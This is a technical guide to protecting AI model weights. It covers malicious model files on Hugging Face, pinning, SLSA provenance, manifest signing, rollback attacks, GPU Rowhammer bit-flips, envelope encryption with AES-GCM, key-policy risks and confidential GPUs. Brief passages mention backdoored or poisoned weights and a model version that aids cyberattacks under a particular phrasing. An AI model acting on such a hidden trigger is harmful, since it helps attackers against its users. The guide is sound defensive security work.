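Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all from Hugging Face, where they made up about one in 2,600 of the 105,000 models scanned. They describe only a few of the 41 as real-world malware. One of those gave the attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. It had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times without any scanner catching it.

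ModelScan detected 29% of the 41 models, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. These shares may overstate how well the scanners work, because the 41 include only models that ModelShield caught. Fickling's 80% is also weak evidence of accuracy if it flags nearly every harmless file too.

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports a similar rate, with 23 suspicious models among 77,974 from Hugging Face, or about one in 3,400. But in *4M Models Scanned* (2025), the security company Protect AI counted 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models after scanning 1.41 million repositories. If each model is one repository, that's 3.7%, nearly a hundred times the rate Ali and Case found. The rate is probably higher mainly because Protect AI flags any file that could run code, whatever its purpose.

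Nguyen and colleagues searched public code for the names of 16,977 flagged models from Protect AI's database. They found that 3,757 of the models (22.1%) were each used by at least one open-source project, and the names appeared in more than 5,000 code repositories. One text classifier with 655,000 downloads appeared in 449 repositories, and developers had fine-tuned 24 further models from it. Here too, many of the flags must be false alarms, so these counts don't show how many projects run malware. They do suggest that a public warning has little effect on which models developers use.

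So malicious models are rare, and a team that picked 50 new uploads a year at random would have about a 2% chance of getting one. But a single one could reach the weights, and scanners are too unreliable to be the only check. The team should open the spam filter in a sandbox that has no network connection and holds nothing of value, copy the numbers into a safetensors file, and delete the sandbox, keeping only the new file. This removes any malicious instructions but not a backdoor in the weights, so the team still has to test how well the filter sorts spam.

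### Pinned dependencies and internal mirrors

The library that runs the filter needs different treatment because it is code that has to run. It probably depends on dozens of other libraries, which have dependencies of their own. If the team installs the latest version of each, anyone who takes over one maintainer's account can put code on the team's machines by publishing an update.

Pinning keeps a project from automatically installing a library version that an attacker has published or altered. The team keeps a list of every library the project uses, including those that other libraries depend on, with an exact version number and the hash of the file. If an attacker publishes version 2.4.2, a project pinned to 2.4.1 won't install it. If the attacker replaces 2.4.1 itself, the hash no longer matches and the installation stops. The owner of a model repository can also swap a file at any time,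 so developers can pin models too, by naming an exact revision.

However, a pinned project also misses security fixes. Someone has to review updates regularly, or the team will be running software with publicly known vulnerabilities.

The training zone has no route to the internet, so the approved files have to come from an internal mirror, a server that holds the company's own copies. A mirror also gives the team one place to scan everything, and builds keep working if the original files disappear from the internet. But a mirror that automatically copies every new release will copy malicious ones too. Waiting a week or so before adding new versions, except for urgent fixes, gives other people time to discover a malicious one. The mirror needs strong protection, since anyone who can change its files can put malicious code on every machine that installs from it.

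It also helps to install less software. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covers programs that decrypt weights inside protected hardware, but much of its advice applies to any sensitive program. It recommends starting from an empty container, adding only the libraries the program needs and auditing those libraries. The tools that build the program need the same care. The paper cites a 2016 conference talk about a vendor whose build tools travelled over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have inserted malware into them.

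### Tracing a program back to its source

Pinning ensures that the team gets the same file every time, but not that the file matches the source code reviewers read. Much software arrives already compiled, or translated into instructions for the processor. Someone who controls the machine that compiles it can add code that isn't in the source.

Build provenance is a record of the source code, build system and steps used to produce a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard that grades how much users can trust this record. The levels below come from SLSA's *Build* track. The last column gives an example of what each level does not protect against.

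| Level | What it requires | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing | Anything |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes, missing documentation | Anyone can forge the record |
| L2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | Tampering after the build | An attacker interferes with the build itself |
| L3 | A hardened build service | Tampering during the build | The source code is malicious |

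Version 1.2 of the SLSA standard brought back a separate track for source code, which covers how each change was made. SLSA also has a draft track for detecting tampering with the core components of the build environment.

Even at L3, users have to trust the build service. A reproducible build removes that need because anyone can repeat it and check the result. One party compiles the source and publishes the resulting file. Others compile the same source independently and compare their files with the published one, byte for byte. If the files match, an attacker could have tampered with the build only by compromising every builder in the same way. The builders discard the extra copies after the comparison.

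Ordinary builds of the same code usually don't match, because compilers and packaging tools insert details such as the current time or list files in a different order. Developers have to remove all these differences. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that this applies to every stage: compiling the program, putting it into a container, and packaging the container for the protected hardware. This can take a lot of work, but they name an existing tool, Bazel, that supports reproducible builds.

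Two other ways to check a compiled program are to analyse the binary or to use a version that an independent organisation or open-source project has already built and vouched for. In binary analysis, specialists use tools such as BinDiff to compare the compiled program with what the source should produce. This works on software that nobody can rebuild exactly, but it takes skill, and a small malicious change is easy to miss among the many harmless differences. If users rely on a version built by others, someone must still have checked it by rebuilding or analysing it, so users should find out who did and how. For a small team, this second option is probably the only realistic choice for most of its software.

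None of these methods works well for weights. Training is in a sense a model's build step, but a second run on thousands of chips rarely produces exactly the same weights, because the chips add numbers in a slightly different order. Repeating the run would also cost as much as the first one. The developer can keep a detailed record of the code, the data hashes and the starting checkpoint, but outsiders can't confirm it by redoing the training, so they have to rely on the developer's signature.

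### Signing the finished model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs the main project for signing models. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer built the software with OpenSSF. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software handles models of any format and size. OpenSSF published a specification for the signatures in June 2025.

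A toy model with three one-character files can show how signing works. The software first computes a SHA-256 hash of each file.

| File | Contents | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 0 | 5feceb66 |
| Tokenizer | a | ca978112 |
| Weights | 1 | 6b86b273 |

It then writes the file names and full hashes into a list called a manifest and signs the manifest with the developer's private key, so one signature covers the whole package. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights of one version with the configuration of another, and every signature would still be valid.

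Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list. Suppose an attacker has changed the one-byte weights file from 1 to 3, which flips a single bit. The new hash begins 4e074085 instead of 6b86b273, so verification fails and the software should refuse to load the model.

The attacker could put the new hash into the manifest, but then the developer's signature would no longer match. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with their own key. That signature would be valid, so the user also has to check who made it. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires the expected signer's name.

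Sigstore is an open-source signing service that spares developers from guarding a private key for years. The developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links that identity to a temporary key. The software signs with the key and then discards it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that a public log called Rekor records the signature, so a company can notice if someone else has signed a model in its name. A company with a secret project may not want even this record to be public, and it can use its own keys instead, which the OpenSSF software also supports.

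Signing a large model takes somewhat longer than signing a small one. At 2 GB a second, hashing 1 TB takes a little over eight minutes, or less if several machines split the files. The machine that loads the model should check the signature immediately before loading. Otherwise, an attacker could swap the files after the check.

The team can use the same system for the spam filter. After converting and testing the filter, they sign it with a company key. The training zone won't load any model without a company signature, including one that somebody downloads and copies in without a check.

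### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF format to sign every version of the models it hosts in its NGC Catalog. OpenSSF reports that it has also integrated a signing prototype into Kaggle, Google's hub for data and models. The prototype signs a model automatically when its author uploads it. Automatic signing seems the right approach, because few authors will take an extra step for security.

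A signature protects users only if they check it, and there is much less evidence that they do. Nguyen and colleagues analysed how 817 code repositories load flagged models, and none of the recurring patterns they found included a check of where the model came from. However, the sample leans towards careless projects, and most of those models probably had no signature to check.

### Poisoned models and old versions

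Google (2025) claims only that the OpenSSF library lets users verify that they have exactly the model its developers created. A signature is not evidence of the model's quality, and if someone poisoned the model during training, the signature may even make things worse by giving users a reason to trust it.

The company can reduce this risk by making the signature the last step of the release. Two people approve the signature after the evaluation team has tested the exact files to be signed and someone has checked the training record. If a backdoor turns up later, the company can at least use the signed hashes to identify which copies have it.

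An attacker can also replace the current model with an older version. Suppose version 3.1 helps with cyberattacks if the user phrases the request in a certain way, and version 3.2 fixes this. An attacker with access to the storage server could then replace 3.2 with 3.1. Because the developer also signed version 3.1, verification succeeds and the flaw returns.

To prevent this, the signed manifest should include a version number, and the loading software should refuse any version below a minimum. The minimum has to be stored where the attacker can't change it, so not on the same storage server. The company could instead publish a signed list of current versions that expires every few days, which would also let it withdraw a bad release. OpenSSF (2025) was still working with other groups to add details such as the model version and training data sources to its signature format.

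### Weights that change in memory

A model is verified before it is loaded, but it may then stay in memory for weeks. An attack called Rowhammer can change it there without changing any file. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in rows packed closely together. If a program reads one row rapidly and repeatedly, charge can leak from a neighbouring row until a bit there flips, even if the program has no permission to access that row.

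In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and assumed that the attacker and the victim take turns on the same card. They could flip only eight bits in the parts of the memory they tested, but flipping one was enough to ruin a model. The table shows the share of images that five older image-recognition models classified correctly before and after one particular bit flipped. The figures are the worst result of 50 attempts on each model.

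| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

With 1,000 categories, random guessing would get 0.1% right. One bit can do this much damage because of how computers store fractions. These models used 16 bits per weight, including five for the exponent, which sets the size of the number. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 typically multiplies the weight by 2 to the power of 16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277. That huge number dominates everything the model computes from it. Flips in the less important bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

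Fifty attempts at the attack took about 30 minutes per model, and eight were usually enough. But the same methods flipped no bits on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory.

In 2025, Lin and colleagues recommended error-correcting code (ECC) as a defence, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit. On the A6000, it slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and took up 6.5% of the memory. Owners can switch it on, but they leave it off on many systems to avoid the slowdown and loss of memory.

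Two later attacks from the same university group go further. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to take control of the tables that determine which program may use which part of GPU memory. They could then read and change anything in that memory, and they copied out a language model's weights. They also changed a single instruction in the NVIDIA library that does the model's arithmetic, which cut accuracy from as much as 80% to 0% without changing the signed weights. The attack needed ECC to be off, which was the default on the cards of two cloud providers they examined.

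In 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues showed in *GPUThor* that ECC can fail too. They found a way to hammer memory much harder and tested it on four NVIDIA workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, they flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. At that rate, two or three flips can land in the same small group of bits, and ECC can repair only one. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error disabled the card until someone reset it. After about four days of preparation, they could also take full control of the host computer in minutes. They didn't measure model accuracy this time, but an attacker with that much control can change any model on the machine.

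NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Error correction (ECC) is still useful because it stops the two earlier attacks. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. Lin and colleagues say a real solution needs better hardware, such as stronger error correction or memory that counts how often a program activates each row.

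For now the 1 TB model is probably safe from this kind of attack. Models of that size normally run on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, and GPUThor flipped no bits in tests on cards of that type. The spam filter could be at risk if it runs on a shared workstation card. The team should keep untrusted programs off any vulnerable card that runs a model. It could also occasionally read the weights back from GPU memory and hash them again, which would reveal a flip like GPUHammer's but not GPUBreach's change to the library.

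## Encrypting the model files and keeping the keys

A signature doesn't stop anyone from reading the model, so the company also encrypts the package before it leaves the release zone. It should sign the package before encrypting it, so that the machine that loads the model can decrypt the files and check the signature on exactly what it is about to run. Encrypting the files is quick and takes little computing power, but it is harder to decide where to keep the keys, who may use them, and what to do if one is stolen or lost.

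### One key for the files, another for the key

The simplest plan would be to send the weights to a key management system (KMS) and let it encrypt them. That doesn't work for large files. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* gives a limit of 64 KiB per request for its own KMS, so the 1 TB model would take more than 15 million requests. The usual solution is envelope encryption, which uses two keys:

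1. The release machine generates a random 256-bit data encryption key (DEK).
2. It encrypts the model files with this data key.
3. It sends the data key, only 32 bytes long, to the KMS. The KMS encrypts ("wraps") it with a second key, the key encryption key (KEK), and returns the result.
4. The machine stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted files and erases the unwrapped one from its memory.

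To decrypt the model, a server sends the wrapped data key to the KMS, gets the unwrapped key back and decrypts the files itself. The KEK never leaves the KMS. A thief who copies everything in storage gets only the encrypted files and the wrapped key, and can't use either without access to the KMS.

Google Cloud recommends generating a new data key for every write. The 240 checkpoints of the two-month training run would then have 240 data keys, and a single KEK could wrap them all. But anyone who can use that KEK can decrypt all 240 checkpoints, which is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies with the same KMS key. One KEK per model is a reasonable compromise.

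The data key has to be truly random. Google Cloud's instructions mention that a tool such as OpenSSL can derive a key from a password, but that's a bad idea for a file this valuable. A password that someone can remember is far easier to guess than 256 random bits.

Cloud providers encrypt stored files by default. Google Cloud does so with keys in its own internal service. This protects the files if someone steals a disk from the data centre, but not if someone logs in with a stolen password, because the storage service automatically decrypts the files for any account with permission to read them. A company therefore has to add its own layer of encryption with a key that those accounts can't use.

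### Splitting the terabyte

AES, the standard encryption method, scrambles one 16-byte block at a time. In AES-GCM, the software uses AES to scramble a series of counter values rather than the weights themselves, which gives a long stream of random-looking bits called the keystream. Wherever the keystream has a 1, the software flips the corresponding bit of the file. To decrypt the file, the software generates the same keystream and flips those bits back.

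Each block that goes into AES consists of a 12-byte nonce ("number used once") and a 4-byte counter. The counter has about 4.3 billion values (2^32), and each covers 16 bytes of the file, so it runs out after about 64 GiB. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), the NIST standard also known as SP 800-38D, sets the exact limit at 2^39 − 256 bits per operation. That is 32 bytes less than 64 GiB because GCM uses one counter value for the check value and leaves another unused.

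The company therefore has to split the model into at least 15 pieces, each with its own nonce and 16-byte check value. Smaller pieces are more practical because software shouldn't use any decrypted data until it has verified the check value for the whole piece, and with the largest pieces it would have to hold 64 GiB in memory until then. The last column of the table shows how many times the company could encrypt the whole model under one key if it picked nonces at random, a limit explained below.

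| Piece size | Pieces in 1 TB | Total size of check values | Full encryptions per key with random nonces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KiB | 244 million | 3.9 GB | 17 |
| 1 MiB | 953,675 | 15 MB | 4,503 |
| 64 MiB | 14,902 | 238 kB | 288,214 |
| Just under 64 GiB | 15 | 240 bytes | 286 million |

At 64 MiB, the check values add 238 kB to a terabyte, and a damaged piece is quick to fetch again.

Encryption takes little time. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that one core of a recent Intel server processor can encrypt up to about 13.9 GB a second with AES-256-GCM. At that speed, encrypting the model takes about 72 seconds. Pieces of the model can be encrypted separately, so eight cores could finish in nine seconds if the drive could keep up, which it often can't. Encrypting a checkpoint every six hours would use about 0.3%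 of one core's time, so performance is not a good reason to leave checkpoints unencrypted.

### Why a nonce must never repeat

If the software uses the same key and nonce twice, it generates the same keystream twice. Four bits are enough to show the damage:

| | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1010 | 0011 |
| Keystream | 0110 | 0110 |
| Encrypted | 1100 | 0101 |

A thief who has only the two encrypted files can compare them bit by bit and mark each difference with a 1, which gives 1001. Comparing the two originals gives the same result, because the shared keystream cancels out. If the thief knows the first original, 1010, they can flip its first and last bits to get the second, 0011.

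A company might fine-tune a public model and, through a bug, encrypt both the public version and its private one with the same key and nonces. Because anyone can download the public version, a thief with both encrypted files could work out the private one without learning the key.

A repeated nonce also defeats the protection against tampering. Dworkin explains that an attacker can probably use the two encrypted files to work out the secret value behind the check values. The attacker can then change a file and compute a valid check value for it. Dworkin calls the rule against repeats almost as important as keeping the key secret. Günther (2026), in *AEAD Limits*, a draft guide to how much data one key can safely protect, likewise limits AES-GCM to one use of each combination of key and nonce. A related method, AES-GCM-SIV, tolerates a limited number of repeats.

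Choosing nonces at random is one way to avoid repeats, but two could still match by chance, so Dworkin allows at most 2^32 encryptions per key with random nonces. That many nonces form about 2^63 pairs, and each pair of 96-bit nonces has a 1 in 2^96 chance of matching. The chance of any match is therefore about 1 in 2^33, or one in 8.6 billion, which is within the standard's maximum of 1 in 2^32. No company will get near the limit with 64 MiB pieces, but a company using 4 KiB pieces would exceed it while encrypting the 18th copy.

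The alternative to random nonces is to use a counter. Dworkin suggests using the first 32 bits of the nonce to identify the machine and the other 64 as a counter. The limit of 2^32 doesn't apply to 96-bit nonces made this way. Random nonces also reduce the security of GCM to less than 128 bits, according to Preuß Mattsson's *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)*. For the example model, the nonce can be the piece number, from 0 to 14,901, as long as every write gets a new data key.

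Counting fails if the counter goes back to zero. If the machine crashes halfway through a checkpoint and restarts with the same key, it may encrypt newer weights with nonces it has already used. The same problem occurs if two machines share the work under one key and both start at zero. It is safest for a restarted job to generate a new data key and start again from the first piece, which loses at most a few minutes.

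These limits are still current. NIST marked the standard (NIST, 2007) for revision in March 2024, but there was no draft when its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) came out in June. NIST plans to drop check values shorter than 96 bits. It also proposes a wider variant, wGCM, that would allow 2^64 encryptions per key, because the busiest users of GCM have to change keys too often (NIST, *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, 2025). A company that encrypts a few hundred large files with full 128-bit check values doesn't have that problem and has no reason to wait for the revision.

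### Keeping the pieces in order

Splitting the model creates a new risk. Each piece has its own check value, so an attacker without the key might swap two pieces or leave some out, and every remaining piece would still pass its check. The model's layers could then be in the wrong order.

AES-GCM can prevent this because its check value can also cover information that the software doesn't encrypt, called additional authenticated data. Dworkin gives sequence numbers in network messages as an example. For the model, the software would include the model's name and version and each piece's position, such as "piece 700 of 14,902".

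When the loading software reaches the 700th position, it supplies that label itself and recomputes the check value. If an attacker has put piece 701 there, the values don't match, because the software computed piece 701's original value with a different label. The total in the label lets the software detect if the last hundred pieces are missing. A piece from an older version fails because both its version number and its data key are different.

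The labels can't stop an attacker from replacing the whole set, including the wrapped key, with a complete older version. Only the version number in the signed manifest and a minimum version in the loading software prevent that. The signature is also necessary because anyone who has the data key can encrypt altered weights and produce valid check values for them, but can't produce the company's signature.

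### The right to edit the policy is the right to decrypt

The KEK usually sits in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates, wraps and unwraps keys internally. It is designed to prevent even its administrators from copying the keys out. Without an HSM, the KEK is in the memory of an ordinary server, where an intruder might find it.

An HSM still unwraps a data key for any account that the rules allow, even if the request is a bad idea. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker facing a KMS needs authorization in the policy rather than knowledge of the key. The policy is a short text that lists what each account and program may do with each key. It can also require proof that a request comes from approved software in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

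Anyone who can edit the key's policy can therefore decrypt the model, whatever the policy currently allows. *Default key policy*, a page from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, says that key administrators can manage a key but not encrypt or decrypt with it. It also warns that they can give themselves these permissions, because they can change the policy. Anyone who manages a key's tags and aliases can do the same if the policy uses these to decide who has access.

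The default settings make the group even larger. If a program creates a key without specifying a policy, AWS gives the key a single rule, which lets the whole account control access through AWS's general permission system. Anyone who can set general permissions in that account can then give themselves access to use the key. AWS's *Least-privilege permissions* recommends limiting who can set these permissions and monitoring changes to them.

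A company should therefore treat everyone who can edit the policy as able to read the weights, and vet them the same way as people who have that access. It should require two people for each edit and send an alert when it happens. detection.fyi's *AWS KMS Key Policy Updated via PutKeyPolicy*, a published rule for spotting such changes in AWS logs, advises restricting permission to edit the policy to "break-glass" roles, which exist only for emergencies.

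The company also needs to remove old program versions from the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the company replaces a flawed model-loading program but leaves the old version in the policy, an attacker could start the old version, exploit the flaw and have the KMS release the key to it.

### Three places to run the KMS

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for a KMS when the model runs on a cloud provider's servers.

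| Where the KMS runs | Who could still decrypt the model |
|---|---|
| With the cloud provider, in the model owner's account | The provider, anyone who takes over the provider, and anyone who takes over an administrator's account at the model owner |
| On the model owner's own machine | The owner's KMS administrators, and anyone who breaks into the machine or tricks it with a false proof of identity |
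| Inside the TEE that runs the model | Anyone who breaks the TEE or gets malicious code into the approved program |

The provider's own KMS is the most convenient option, since it often has built-in support for TEEs. The paper describes how it could fail on AWS. An attacker takes over an administrator's account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and looks up which key protects them. The attacker then edits the policy and asks the KMS to decrypt the weights, without having to break any encryption.

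The provider is also a risk, because it runs the KMS and could bypass the policy. One small sign of this is that a customer who deletes the only user with access to a key can contact AWS Support to regain control of it, according to AWS's documentation. That's useful, but it means someone other than the customer can change who controls the key.

A model owner that runs the KMS on its own machine no longer has to trust the provider with the key. This moves the risk of an attacker editing the policy to a place where the owner has more control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that it eliminates the risk, which seems too strong, because the owner's machine has rules and administrators too. The connection also now crosses an outside network, and the owner's engineers have to protect the keys and check proofs from TEEs correctly. A small mistake in that check could release the key to the wrong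 program, so a company without specialists may well be safer with the provider's KMS.

The third option removes the outside connection, and the key never exists outside the TEE, so not even the owner's staff can copy it. RAND's top two levels, SL4 and SL5, require keys to be isolated in this way, and according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, this effectively means using the third option. It is also the hardest to build. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key would have to stay in the encrypted memory of a program that never stops running. A power cut would erase the key, so the company would need several such programs in different buildings to avoid losing the model.

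For most companies, the provider's KMS with a strict policy is good enough. The other two make sense if the company is planning for attacks by the provider or a foreign government. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service overview* similarly suggests that customers might use software keys for their least sensitive data and external keys for their most sensitive.

### Logging the key, and taking it offline

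A KMS can help detect theft because every new attempt to decrypt the model has to go through it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use. A server unwraps the data key once, when it loads the model. If 20 servers each restart once a week, the log should show about 20 requests a week, all from known machines, and an extra request at 3 a.m. is worth investigating.

However, the log does not record every decryption, because a server that has the unwrapped data key can decrypt that copy of the model repeatedly without contacting the KMS. A thief who copies the key from the server's memory can do the same on another machine, and the log will show only the original, legitimate request.

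For particularly dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline by default and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. If the company loads the model once a month and connects the KMS for an hour each time, an attacker with a stolen password can use it for only one of the roughly 730 hours in a month, while staff are watching. But if a server crashes at night, it stays down until someone comes in to connect the KMS. That's acceptable for an internal research model that runs on a few machines, but a public service that starts new servers all day can't work this way.

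### What rotation does and doesn't do

Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one. Google Cloud recommends rotating KEKs regularly and after a suspected incident, but AWS advises against rotation unless a law, contract or company policy requires it.

By default, AWS's automatic rotation creates new key material every 365 days, which the KMS uses for new wrapping. It keeps all the old material so that customers can still open their old files. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* says that rotation doesn't re-encrypt any data, replace the data keys or help if someone has stolen a data key. A KEK also isn't used enough to weaken it, since it may wrap only a few hundred data keys in its life.

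AWS has the better argument for model weights. Yearly rotation may satisfy an auditor, but every wrapped key from earlier years still opens the same file. The response to a theft matters more, and it depends on what the thief has.

| What the thief has | What the company can still do |
|---|---|
| Permission to use the KMS | Withdraw the permission and check the log for data keys already unwrapped |
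| The KEK, but no wrapped data keys | Wrap every data key again under a new KEK and delete the old wrapped copies |
| A data key, but not the encrypted files | Encrypt the files again with a new data key and delete the old ones, including backups |
| A data key and the files it opens | Nothing that gets the model back |

One core can decrypt and re-encrypt the 1 TB model in less than three minutes, plus the time to read and write the files. Finding every old copy takes much longer, unless the company has kept its inventory up to date. It makes sense to practise the whole procedure once before an emergency.

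### Forgotten copies and lost keys

Encryption protects only the encrypted copies of a model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if training happens outside a TEE, an unencrypted model exists before anyone prepares it for release, and that insecure backups can undo all later protection. They suggest destroying the unencrypted files as soon as the encrypted package is ready, or training and encrypting the model inside a TEE.

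Unencrypted copies of the weights can be hard to destroy. Many storage systems take automatic snapshots, so a file that an engineer deletes on Monday may still exist in Sunday's snapshot. The encryption program may also have left temporary files behind. It's better never to write unencrypted weights to a drive. The training software can encrypt each checkpoint in memory and store only the result, so any snapshot or backup of that drive contains encrypted weights.

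RAND lists both encryption and regular backups as controls for model weights. The two are compatible if the company backs up the encrypted files with their wrapped data keys and backs up the KEK separately, because someone who steals the backup of the files then still needs access to the KMS to decrypt them.

If the company loses the KEK, it loses every model whose data key that KEK wrapped. The encrypted files remain in storage, but nobody can decrypt them. An attacker can therefore make the models unrecoverable by deleting the 32-byte KEK instead of a whole set of backups. By default, key administrators on AWS can schedule a key for deletion. The company can remove this permission, and someone who notices in time can cancel the deletion. A company that imports its own key material has to keep a copy, because AWS doesn't recover imported material. The key stops working as soon as that material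 expires.

A backup of the KEK is worth stealing, so a company may want to divide it among several people. Secret sharing does this with geometry. Suppose the secret is 7. The company draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives three people one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7. One person can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. If the company uses a parabola instead of a line, it can require three people out of, say, five. If two of the five leave or die, the others can still recover the key.

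### Stealing the files now and decrypting them later

Encrypted weights are useless without the key, so companies can store them with less protection than the running model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept this, but warn that a thief can keep the encrypted files and decrypt them later, possibly by breaking into the KMS, exploiting a weakness in the encryption method or using a powerful quantum computer.

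The break-in seems the most likely of these, because it needs no scientific advance. If the thief took the wrapped data key along with the files, anyone who gains permission to use the KEK five years later can unwrap it, because AWS keeps the old key material until the customer deletes the key. By then, the model will probably have lost most of its commercial value, but it may still help someone make a weapon.

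A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve methods, which computers have long used to agree on a shared key over a network. A spy who had recorded the connection between a server and the KMS could then recover the data key that passed through it. AES-256 is much less vulnerable, because the best quantum method known for guessing a key would take about 2^128 steps, which is out of reach.

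In August 2024 NIST published a standard for the replacement, ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on keys designed to resist quantum computers. Web browsers and large cloud providers have since added it to ordinary encrypted connections, usually together with an older method, so that an attacker would have to break both. AWS supports it for connections to its KMS.

One step still lacks post-quantum encryption. When AWS's KMS releases a data key to a program in one of its TEEs, it encrypts the key for that program, and AWS's *RecipientInfo* lists a form of RSA as the only valid method. The RSA-encrypted key normally travels inside an encrypted connection. If that connection uses ML-KEM all the way from the KMS into the TEE, a spy who records it shouldn't be able to reach the RSA layer. Companies should check that it does, because the connection won't use ML-KEM if the program in the TEE has a library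 too old to support it, even if the KMS supports it.

The wrapped key in storage has no such outer layer, so the KEK that protects it should be an AES key, not an RSA key. When the company permanently retires a model that has its own KEK, it can delete that KEK. This makes every encrypted copy of the model unreadable, including those in forgotten backups and any a thief has saved, unless the thief already has the data key or someone finds a way to break AES.

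## Decrypting a model only on servers that prove what they run

A server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, but the owner of the 1 TB model may not control that server, for example when renting machines from a cloud provider or installing the model in a customer's data centre. A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets the owner release the data key only to a machine that has proved which program it is running in memory that the machine's operator can't read.

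### Why not compute on encrypted weights?

Homomorphic encryption would let a server run a model without decrypting it. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, 2 and 3, and the owner encrypts them by multiplying each by a secret key, 7, which gives 14 and 21. A user's question becomes the inputs 4 and 5. The server computes 14 × 4 + 21 × 5 = 161 without knowing the real weights. The owner divides 161 by 7 and gets 23, which equals 2 × 4 + 3 × 5.

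Anyone could break this toy cipher. Secure versions turn the numbers into much larger encrypted objects and add random noise to them. The noise grows with every calculation, so the software regularly has to reduce it with a step that takes a lot of computation. Language models also use other functions, which the software has to approximate with long series of additions and multiplications.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that the method was not mature enough for the scale and speed of AI services. They didn't quantify the slowdown, but a service can tolerate very little. If a model normally writes 50 tokens a second, a thousandfold slowdown would reduce that to one token every 20 seconds, and a 500-token answer would take nearly three hours. For now, large models have to run on decrypted weights, so the hardware around them has to protect the weights.

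### The protected virtual machine

Cloud customers usually rent virtual machines, and the hypervisor, the software that divides up the physical machine, can normally read everything in their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this by turning a virtual machine into a TEE, called a confidential virtual machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that each confidential virtual machine gets its own temporary key. Hardware on the processor encrypts data on the way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data.

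A TEE also disables debugging features that would let an outsider pause the program or watch it run. But it can't guarantee that the program keeps running, because whoever controls the machine can still turn it off.

For an AI model, the program in the TEE is a loader that fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them and runs the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the loader's files are normally unencrypted, so they must not contain secrets. The owner sends the secrets later, and the same loader can run many models. The loader should do nothing with the weights except run the model, because the TEE will protect a badly written program just as well as a good one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) likewise limits the guarantee to a "correctly constructed" program.

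### Extending the protection to the GPU

Large models run on GPUs, which have their own memory outside the processor's TEE. NVIDIA sold the first GPUs with built-in confidential computing, starting with the Hopper-generation H100. The newer B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation. When one of these GPUs starts in confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host machine from accessing the protected part of the GPU's memory. The GPU then agrees on keys with its driver in the confidential virtual machine.

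The processor and GPU still have to exchange data over the PCIe connection between them, which an attacker might tap. The sender encrypts the data with AES-GCM and puts it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The receiver copies it into its own protected memory and decrypts it.

Gu and colleagues tested how well an H100 blocks access from the host by trying to read all 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control area. In ordinary mode 7.94% returned a value, but in confidential mode only 1,042 positions (0.02%) did. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what all of those do, because the company doesn't publish the details. They also found unencrypted control information that lets an attacker follow some of the GPU's activity and possibly repeat or reorder commands.

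They couldn't directly check the path that carries the weights, because it runs through closed NVIDIA software. Asad and Grunseid later found some evidence that this path is encrypted, at least on a B200. While copying 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the processor, they recorded 8.44 GiB being decrypted.

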